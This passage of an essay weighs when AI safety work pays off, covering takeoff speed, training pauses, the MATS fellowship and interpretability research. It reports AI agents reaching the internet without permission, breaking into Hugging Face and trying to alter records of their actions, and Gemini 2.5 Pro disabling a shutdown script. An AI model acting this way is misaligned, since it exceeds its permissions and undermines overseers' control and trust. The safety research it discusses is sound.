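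One of Shlegeris's examples is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can see the weaknesses in their answers. He had thought that only safety specialists would propose such methods, but he came to expect that ordinary developers would use simple versions anyway, since using today's AI to help check the next one is an obvious idea. On this view, the specialists contributed by working out in advance how far these methods could go.

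Work on a method that companies will adopt anyway is valuable mostly in a fast takeoff. Research on faults that customers don't notice, such as an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, is more likely to keep its value at either speed, because companies have less commercial reason to do it.

The economist Robin Hanson goes further, arguing that most early effort is unnecessary without a sudden takeoff. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he describes "foom" as a local explosion in which, within hours to months, one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. If that doesn't happen, he expects society to handle AI much as it handles firms, cities and nations. Most of these already have much more power than most individuals, but law, competition, social norms and politics generally keep them under control. He thinks developers should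 take care not to lose control of their own systems, but everyone else can mostly wait. The only other reason he sees for early public effort is a wish to control all future generations, which he considers very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

Hanson's reasons for waiting resemble Ord's point about nearsightedness. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent now have other uses. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic quotes a passage comparing the present to 1500, when people could do little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons. The critic believes software could surpass humanity rapidly and calls this "a huge crux" of the disagreement.

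One weakness in Hanson's argument is that foom combines a fast takeoff with a single winner, and the first can happen without the second. If five companies all went from human-level to far superhuman AI in the same three months, none of them would be stronger than the rest of the world, but courts and legislatures would still be too slow to respond. His case for waiting depends on institutions keeping up, so a fast takeoff weakens it even when several developers advance together.

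The other weakness is that Hanson wanted people to learn from systems in actual use, and they now can, so some of his reason for waiting has gone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

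### Whether a late arrival means a slow takeoff

Forethought expects AI that arrives late to take off more slowly. The same obstacles could explain both the delay and the slow takeoff. Suppose AI takes until 2045 because each improvement needs much more research than the last, or because researchers can only test new ideas with enormous experiments. Either obstacle would still slow progress after AI systems took over the research, so a late arrival would be evidence for a slow takeoff.

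The link doesn't hold if AI is late for some other reason. Researchers might lack one necessary idea for twenty years while engineers build ever larger data centres for other software. Whoever found the idea could then use all that hardware at once. Hanson's foom scenario also starts with one big innovation in a system's design. Nor would the link hold if AI were late because training had been deliberately halted, since that delay would not be evidence of how hard the remaining steps are.

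A moderate correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff makes little difference to the invented example. If early and late arrival are equally likely, and 70% of early arrivals are fast while 70% of late ones are slow, the expected values are 4.85 for the student programme, 2.5 for the company rule and 4.35 for the public safety tests, so their ranking doesn't change. But the probability of the early, fast scenario rises from 25% to 35%. People in that scenario would have little time both before and after human-level AI, so the correlation strengthens the case for some efforts that work within months.

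### Halting training while hardware improves

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that an *early* arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, which is almost the opposite of Forethought's view. He considers this combination the safest of the four. He thinks that if AI comes soon, developers can coordinate more easily and there is less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use for more capable AI. OpenAI profits from moving quickly, so the argument needs careful examination, but the concern about overhang applies to any proposal to pause.

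Suppose the largest clusters, the groups of linked chips that train a model together, become 2.5 times as powerful each year. If governments ban larger training runs for two years while manufacturers keep improving and selling chips, developers will have $2.5^2 = 6.25$ times as much computing power when the ban ends. They can then scale up training in one step instead of gradually over two years.

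The jump could be larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would be nearly 11-fold over two years. It also cites an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If this continued during the ban, the 6.25-fold increase in hardware would be equivalent to a 56-fold increase. Another estimate puts the improvement at only 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training, which a ban on large runs would still allow. The combined increase would then be about 14-fold.

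All of these figures are based on the assumption that the ban doesn't affect chip production. But companies buy AI chips because they expect to use them, so a ban that investors expected to last would reduce orders. Ord thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment. He also thinks governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. He admits that a moratorium might instead leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends.

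Governments could also lift the ban in stages. If they let the largest permitted training run double every three months, developers would take about eight months to use the 6.25-fold increase. This works only if governments can keep enforcing the limit after the ban.

Even a badly designed halt gives people some extra time. Suppose hardware and better methods each contribute half of AI progress, and a six-month halt stops work on methods but not on hardware. When training resumes, developers immediately gain the three months' worth of progress that the new hardware allows. The halt therefore adds six months with today's systems and removes three months with more capable ones. It does harm only if a month in that later period is worth more than twice as much as a month now. A later month may well be worth that much, since safety researchers would be working on systems much closer to the dangerous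 ones.

Overhang is also a risk if advanced AI arrives early. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at about today's running costs. That developer would gain this workforce even if nobody had paused AI development.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

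If time is most valuable when dangerous systems are close, the best moment for a pause is near the end of development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concludes that under many assumptions developers should move quickly until they can deploy AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it.

Bostrom's model divides the time before launch into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Once they have AGI, they can run it in confinement, look for its failures and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom assumes that safety then improves very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, before returns diminish. In the model, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some cases it is also best to speed up the first phase, to reach the period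 of rapid progress sooner.

Speeding up is best only because of how he counts the costs of delay. Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today and leaves out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have about 1,400 years if it went well. An immediate launch with a probability $x$ of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

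$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Anyone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will accept much less risk, and Bostrom notes that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile.

The case for pausing late depends much less on this ethical choice. It rests only on the assumption that safety research goes faster when the real system is available. People who care about future generations can accept that too, so they could favour both slow progress now and a pause at the end.

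In a fast takeoff, the late pause would be difficult to carry out. Bostrom's pause delays deployment while researchers use the AI inside the company for safety work. But internal use also speeds up AI companies' own research, so a developer could hold back a product for six months while its systems made themselves far more capable. The pause would have to cover research on making AI more capable, and the developer would have to recognise the right moment to stop and be willing to do so. Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

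### How strong the feedback loop is now

A fast takeoff would most likely come from AI systems that build better AI researchers, which then speed up the next round of research. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff speeds, illustrated this in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 with the example of one AI worker that writes one research paper a month. After three months, its three papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two workers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish it in two months and progress accelerates, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows.

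The dividing line is six papers, which is twice the effort of the previous doubling. Data on image-recognition software fell very slightly on the accelerating side, though Davidson stressed that the data were noisy and might not apply to AGI. He also pointed out that progress could be ten times faster for a while even if it later slowed.

Chan and colleagues measure the same balance with a number $r$, and progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both well-known critics of rapid AI development, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite historical estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range after AI fully automated AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so a year of progress at today's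 pace would take about five weeks.

Several things might hold back an intelligence explosion. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they do. Some tasks may also resist automation, and training a new model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible but that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one.

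Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the gap. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration requires a result above 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The fraction compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency ($g_A$) with the growth of research effort ($g_R$). The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. A very low value for any of these three quantities can prevent acceleration, even if AI does all the research.

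On the available data, the condition holds only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score of AI ability, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The authors estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. If these gains compounded, ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% and about four times as productive at 15%. The 9% figure is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the authors say the gain per point has been rising.

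They also describe a takeoff that fits neither the fast nor the slow category. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process, then stall because another part hasn't improved. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, even perfect code would run only twice as fast. Progress could come in spurts, and people might wrongly conclude that the danger is over when one ends. AI could also become extremely good at optimising algorithms while remaining much less useful in the wider economy.

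According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI did 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only at a high level. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only $1/0.74 = 1.35$ times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, so the true figure could be higher, as METR's November estimate of very roughly double the historical pace suggests. But METR estimated Anthropic's pace of AI development at only one time, which can't show whether the pace keeps rising with each new gain in capability, as a self-sustaining takeoff requires.

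### Ord's objection to a runaway explosion

Models of this feedback loop often make the rate of improvement depend on a power of the AI's current capability $A$:

$$\dot{A}=kA^{q}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is how fast capability increases and $k$ is a constant. If $q$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $q$ is even slightly higher, capability goes to infinity at a finite date. Modellers don't believe this would happen, but they use the formula as a guide to how explosive growth could be before some limit stops it.

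Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the sharp division comes from the choice of formula. With $\dot{A}=A\log A$, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. He also argues that the usual models neglect the *generation time*, the time one AI system takes to produce the next. If each generation takes three months, there are only four a year, and capability can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. It could become infinite only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero. If the generation time halved each time, from three months to six weeks to three weeks, infinitely many generations would fit into six months. Real training runs and experiments take some minimum time, and Ord expects growth to stop accelerating in this way once developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

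This makes an infinite explosion less likely, but a takeoff can be fast without one. Suppose the generation time fell to a week and stayed there, and each generation made AI 5% more efficient to run. After a year, the same computers could run nearly 13 times as many AI workers. Ord also thinks self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous without explosive growth, because capabilities research could advance faster than safety research, and society could miss the chance to learn from less powerful systems.

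How short the loop can become therefore matters for safety work. Davidson expects developers to trade some improvement for speed. If better methods made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company could train its next model for one month instead of three and still get a 3,333-fold gain. Many improvements made after the main training run need less than 1% of that run's computing power. An outside team that needs six weeks to test a model could not keep up with a one-month loop.

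## Training new safety researchers: the MATS programme and the growth of the field

Testing teams, research groups and government AI offices all need staff who already know the subject. Training them is one of the slower ways to reduce AI risks, and much of its value depends on whether they finish in time. One of the best-documented programmes is MATS, a nonprofit research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with working safety researchers. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, with help from over 100 mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and smaller groups (MATS, 2026).

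### From application to first job

Applicants start with a form that takes one or two hours. Those who advance go through reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they want to work with. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions (2026), not published on the MATS website, describes the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied, and language models screened and scored their applications. Roughly 600 reached the last stage, and each mentor's team then ranked the applicants it wanted. About 120 people, or one in 18 applicants, received offers.

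Fellows work full time for 12 weeks, usually on independent projects. Each fellow defines a project with a mentor in the first weeks, writes a research plan, and presents a poster to others in the field at the end. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks in regularly, helps when the project stalls and gives career advice.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. About 75% of fellows continue. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants, according to its *Winter 2024* page.

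The process takes more than a year from application to the end of an extension. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists an application deadline of 6 September 2026, offers in November and a programme from 19 January to 10 April 2027. If extensions begin about two weeks later, as they usually do, fellows who take one will finish 13 to 20 months after applying. To train more people, MATS added a ten-week autumn cohort this year, bringing the total to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

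While raising money for its 2026 programmes, MATS estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. That excludes staff and offices MATS would pay for anyway, and mentors volunteer their time. The terms for winter 2027 look more expensive. MATS (2026) offers fellows $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over 12 weeks, that is about $17,700 in stipend and up to $44,000 in computing, before housing, meals and travel.

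### What alumni would have done anyway

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded a safety organisation or research team. One such organisation is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

The 80% figure is hard to check. MATS's last formal impact report, from 2024, covers the 2021 to 2023 cohorts. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, 78% of the 72 respondents worked on alignment. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the survey confirms alignment work for about 36% of all alumni. If half of those who didn't reply also worked on alignment, the true share would be about 63%.

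A smaller follow-up, which MATS reported in December 2024, had weaker results. Within five months of finishing the spring 2024 extension, 61% of scholars worked full time on AI safety, 22% did some related work and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. The percentages suggest a group of about 18 people, so each person accounts for five or six points. The 61% figure may also be low partly because MATS asked so soon.

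Even a perfect count of alumni in safety jobs would not measure MATS's effect, because people who apply to a safety fellowship already want to work on safety. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said a technology job outside alignment. So more than a third expected to do this kind of research anyway, though perhaps more slowly or less well.

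In MATS's 2024 report, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months. 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that figure combines two very different levels of confidence.

MATS can change a graduate's career without adding a researcher to the field, because the graduate may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Alumni often credit MATS with things that help them compete for jobs. In a 2025 survey that the same unsigned analysis covers, 32 MATS alumni named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A reference can still be useful to the field if it saves an employer months of searching, but that is a smaller benefit than an extra researcher. The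 analysis treats the survey as an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

MATS could get much better evidence of whether it brings people into safety work by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. In summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Application data explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, so the last people admitted and the first turned away are probably very similar. If both groups ended up in safety work equally often, the programme would have done little to bring people into the field.

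A comparison of 120 fellows with 63 people on the waiting list could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 20 percentage points, so several programmes would have to pool their data to detect smaller ones. A recent audit of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, found that none had published any comparison with rejected applicants.

People who run fellowships object that such a study, by comparing applicants at the cut-off, would measure the programme's effect only on borderline applicants and miss most of its value, because a few exceptional fellows in each cohort may achieve more than all the others combined. But the exceptional fellows are also the most likely to have found a safety job without help, so their achievements are weak evidence for the programme. In its advertisement for an *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS calls its understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative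 than it should be" and says it wants to measure its counterfactual, marginal impact.

### How many people work in the field

In 2025 the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or by about 40% a year, though the growth rate usually quoted with these totals is 21%.

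The two rates measure different things. The 21% covers only technical staff and comes from a curve fitted to data for 2010 to 2025. Those data count each organisation's present staff in every year since it was founded. A group founded in 2015 that has ten researchers today counts as having had ten in 2015, and Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers count from 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

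The 40% annual growth figure may be too high, because the 2025 count included organisations that the earlier one had missed. Between the two counts, technical staff grew by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%. The staff numbers are informal estimates from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and at least one organisation appeared twice. The evidence supports only a rough range of 20% to 40% growth a year.

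The number of trainees has grown even faster than the number of jobs. By one estimate, safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the whole field's staff in 2025. The number of new researchers will be smaller, because some fellowships are part-time or remote and some people attend more than one, but a general shortage of junior researchers is still unlikely. Hiring managers have more trouble finding research managers, senior operations staff, grantmakers and researchers experienced enough to supervise others. A fellowship that adds another junior researcher may achieve less than its placement rate suggests, unless it also finds someone to supervise them.

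### When training pays for itself

A simple model shows how much time a training programme needs. Suppose that training one person costs one researcher-year of effort now. After a delay of $L$ years, the recruit adds $g$ researcher-years of safety work each year. By year $T$ the programme has returned $g(T-L)$ researcher-years, and it breaks even when

$$T = L + \frac{1}{g}$$

The programme breaks even after 3.5 years if the delay is 1.5 years, roughly the combined length of MATS and an extension, and the return is 0.5.

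The return $g$ includes only work that the programme caused. If 80% of recruits stay in the field, are 90% as productive as an established researcher, and would have done 30% of that work anyway, then $g$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.7$, or about 0.5. If they would have done 65% of it anyway, $g$ falls to about 0.25 and the programme needs 5.5 years, which is two years longer. No programme has properly measured how much of the work its recruits would have done anyway.

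The number of researcher-years that training takes is uncertain too. MATS advertises a salary of $140,000 to $185,000 for its analyst, so $40,800 would pay for about a quarter of the analyst's year. If training took only 0.3 researcher-years, it would break even after $1.5 + 0.3/0.5 = 2.1$ years. The total would be higher if it included the extension and the mentors' time, and higher still if the fellow would otherwise have done useful safety research.

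The next table applies the model to different kinds of recruit, using invented values for $L$ and $g$ and assuming that each recruit takes up one researcher-year. The last column uses Ord's forecast, which gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 3 years, 20% within 5 and 50% within 12. It assumes that the probability rises evenly between those points, and it leaves out any work done after the twelfth year.

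| Recruit | Delay $L$ (years) | Return $g$ per year | Break-even (years) | Total return if AI comes in 2 years | Expected return over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 3 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Recent graduate on a fellowship | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Mid-career entrant, such as a civil servant moving into AI policy | 1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Experienced machine-learning engineer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 6.9 |

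Experienced engineers do best in every column, but there are far fewer of them and they are harder to recruit. An engineer with a well-paid job and a family may not move for a three-month fellowship. Courses for undergraduates can cost much less per person than a researcher-year, which brings their break-even date forward, but that date can't come before the delay has passed.

All four kinds of recruit look worthwhile on Ord's forecast, because each is expected to return well over the one researcher-year spent on them. But direct work counts for more while the field is small. If a researcher-year now is worth three later ones, the fellowship is still worthwhile, with an expected return of 3.8 researcher-years, but training the undergraduate, with an expected return of 2.5, is not. If AI better than top experts arrives before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues think is 35–65% likely, none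 of the four will have made up for the researcher-year spent on them by then.

If everyone knew when advanced AI would arrive, the best plan in this model would be to put all effort into training until 3.5 years beforehand, then switch entirely to research. Because the date is unknown, a field that put off research while it trained people could have thousands of students and almost no research when AI arrived, so it has to do both at once.

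### The argument over recruiting

The argument for recruiting now, even if there is a fair chance that advanced AI will arrive early, is that trained people can train others, as Ord argued in 2014. The model above doesn't include this effect. Allan Dafoe's ten-year-old field of AI governance, which Ord cites in the Forethought essay, is an example. Part of its growth is visible on Google Scholar, where the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

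This kind of growth produces most of its results late. A field that starts with one person and grows by 50% a year has about 8 people after five years and 58 after ten. Only about 12% of the first decade's work is done in the first five years. If transformative AI had arrived in 2021, governments would have had few specialists to call on, and Dafoe might have done more good by writing policy papers himself. The same arithmetic applies to a field founded in 2026.

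Trained people can also change direction. A researcher who learned to look for hidden behaviour in one kind of model can probably learn to study its successor, and someone who understands both AI and government can move from one proposed law to another. This flexibility is very valuable if advanced AI arrives late, because a plan written for the officials of 2026 may be useless by then and the person who wrote it can write a new one.

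The most immediate drawback of training new researchers is that it takes up mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, 20 mentors supervised 63 MATS scholars, about three each. If each scholar took three hours a week, a mentor would lose nearly three working weeks over a 12-week programme. That loss is small if advanced AI is ten years away, but more serious if it is one year away, because the time comes from the few people best able to work on the systems that matter, when the field can least replace them.

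Fellows contribute to research during the programme and have co-authored more than 160 papers. Some of the benefit therefore comes within the first year, and the assumed delay of 1.5 years is too pessimistic for the best projects. This matters most if advanced AI comes soon. A mentor who expects that can choose fellows who will speed up the mentor's own urgent project, and treat the value of their later careers as a bonus.

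The other worry is that recruits may go on to capability work, which makes AI more powerful rather than safer. Safety and capability research use many of the same skills, and the companies that do the most of both pay very well. If 5% of recruits end up in capability work, and each does as much harm in a year as a full-time safety researcher does good, the return falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the break-even date moves from 3.5 years to 3.7. If each does five times as much harm, the programme takes 5.5 years to break even, and at ten times it never does.

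Nobody has good estimates of either number. The roughly 20% of alumni who aren't in safety might be in universities, unrelated jobs or capability teams, and a safety team at a frontier developer may also help its employer sell more capable models. But MATS may also have drawn some people away from building more capable AI, since 21% of scholars might otherwise have taken another technology job. A programme can reduce the risk of adding to capability work by selecting people for their reasons for joining as well as their technical skill, and by helping them find safety jobs quickly.

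### What AI labour does to the value of junior researchers

Most recruits begin by writing code, running experiments and summarising earlier work. AI systems are getting good at these tasks, so a recruit's most useful years may end before transformative AI arrives. In the model, the deadline then becomes the date when AI can do that person's job more cheaply. An undergraduate who starts training now would need to stay useful until the spring or summer of 2032 to offset one researcher-year. If AI could do all of a junior researcher's work by 2030, they would fall short of that, even if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2040.

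But someone who can direct AI systems and catch their mistakes may become much more productive. If AI help doubled the fellowship graduate's return from 0.5 to 1, the programme would break even after 2.5 years. Recruits who know which experiments are worth running can hand the work to many AI assistants, but AI replaces those who can only carry out instructions. Employers in the field already prefer people who can work with little supervision. Unfortunately, researchers have usually acquired the judgement this requires by doing several years of the routine work that AI is taking over.

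This is a reason to recruit more people who have already developed judgement in another field, and to teach fellows early how to choose research questions and check results. MATS is moving partly in this direction. Its fundraising plans include a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, and this autumn it opened a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

Funders might also prefer to save money for AI labour instead of paying for fellowships. As Forethought points out, once an AI system can do a job, a funder can pay for many copies of it without finding or training candidates. But funders would still need people who could judge the AI's work, and a fast takeoff might leave them only weeks to spend their savings.

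### Value in the four combinations

If advanced AI arrives soon and takeoff is fast, new junior recruits slow safety work down overall, because they take mentors' time and contribute little before it arrives. The exceptions are fellows who help with an urgent project straight away and experienced engineers who need only a few months to adjust. Alumni of earlier cohorts, such as those who joined in 2022, are already working, so MATS's past spending helps in this scenario even if its current spending doesn't.

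If AI arrives early but takes off slowly, people who start training in 2026 will begin work while the systems are still improving, and they can study advanced AI directly. A slow takeoff also attracts many other researchers, so each additional one adds less. But the newcomers will need supervisors, so a fellow with two or three years' experience may do more good by training them than by doing research.

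Training safety researchers is most valuable if advanced AI arrives late and takeoff is fast. The field then has time to grow through several generations of researchers, and those already in place have to do the work because nobody can train more once takeoff begins. If AI arrives late and takeoff is slow, recruits have the longest time to work, but universities and companies will probably train large numbers of safety researchers themselves. Early recruits are then valuable mainly if they start new areas of research or teach everyone else, as happened in AI governance.

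## Interpretability: understanding a model's inner workings before the deadline

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's inner workings produce its behaviour. It is a good test of how much serial depth matters, because fully explaining a large model probably requires many discoveries that build on earlier ones. Nobody is close to a full explanation, but some interpretability tools already help developers check models before release.

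Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and developers can look at every one of them and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. This is a safety problem because a deceptive model could pass any test based only on its answers.

### From activations to features

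A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that change it. The numbers at any layer are called *activations*. Interpretability would be fairly easy if each number stood for one concept, and in image models researchers found a few that seemed to, such as one that responded to cars. In language models, most numbers respond to a mix of unrelated concepts because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, which researchers call *superposition*. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are combinations of activations that correspond to a single concept.

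Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers to represent three concepts: French, legal and angry text. It could give each concept its own direction, with French at $(1, 0)$, legal at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and angry at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A French sentence might produce the activations $(2, 0)$. We can find which concept is present by multiplying the activations by each direction, number by number, and adding the results. French scores 2, while legal and angry both score −1. Treating negative scores as zero leaves only French.

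In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that learns them from a large collection of activations. It converts each set of activations $a$ into feature strengths $f_i$, which are never negative, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\Big\lVert a-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

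Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This pushes the autoencoder to represent each sentence with a few features. In the tiny model, a sentence that is both French and legal, each at strength 2, produces $(1, 1.74)$. The simple scoring method then gives each concept only about 1 instead of 2, because their directions overlap.

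Researchers still have to work out which feature a learned direction represents. They look at the texts where the feature is strongest, guess what those texts have in common, and check whether the guess predicts where the feature appears in new text. Then they change the feature's strength while the model runs. Strengthening a real French feature should make the model more likely to write in French. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

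A *probe* is simpler. If researchers already know which concept they want to find, they collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. In the tiny model, a probe for French would need only the first number. But researchers have to choose a probe's concept in advance, while a sparse autoencoder can turn up concepts that nobody had thought of.

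### Amodei's target for 2027

The best-known deadline for this work comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. He wants a test like a medical scan that would have a high probability of revealing a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

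In Amodei's account of the field's history, discoveries came in a long sequence, each building on earlier ones. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons with clear meanings in image models. From 2021, his colleagues tried the same approach on language models and ran into superposition, which blocked progress until they and others applied sparse autoencoders to it. They had to find features this way before they could trace *circuits*, the links between features. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". However, Amodei thinks the work on circuits has opened many directions that people can pursue in parallel, so extra researchers may be more useful now than before.

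The 2027 goal was much more ambitious than his own forecast. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord's forecast implies roughly a 1 in 8 chance that transformative AI comes before spring 2030 and a 1 in 3 chance before spring 2035. Lifland and colleagues' forecast leaves much less time.

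Amodei argues that interpretability work would still be useful if it missed the deadline, because each advance improves people's ability to find problems. His argument depends largely on whether the early advances produce useful tools.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Some of the most careful evidence on this comes from a Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they helped with a practical task. The results, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025, were worse than the team had hoped. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including some that used *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a probe that used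 only a few clean features to do best on the new examples, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, ordinary probes on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information the task needed.

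The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. For example, prompts from one source tended to end in brackets, and a probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data for which the researchers knew all the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. That is a poor result, although artificial data may not closely resemble a language model.

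By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards solving it. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and giving exploratory work a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before checking whether it has produced anything researchers can test.

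One of the team's examples didn't require looking at the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it had been given conflicting instructions, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

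The team changed its approach only partly because of when it expects AGI to arrive. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values work that pays off in two to five. It thinks scenarios where AGI arrives early are the most important to influence, and today's models are better proxies for the systems in those scenarios. But it would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects long-term progress to come through shorter steps that researchers can check. It thinks either reason alone would justify much of the new approach. The team seems to have moved away from full reverse-engineering more because of disappointing results than because of short timelines, while short timelines made it more interested in urgent problems.

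Neel Nanda, who leads this team, used to work towards the more ambitious goal himself. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

### The case for continuing the ambitious work

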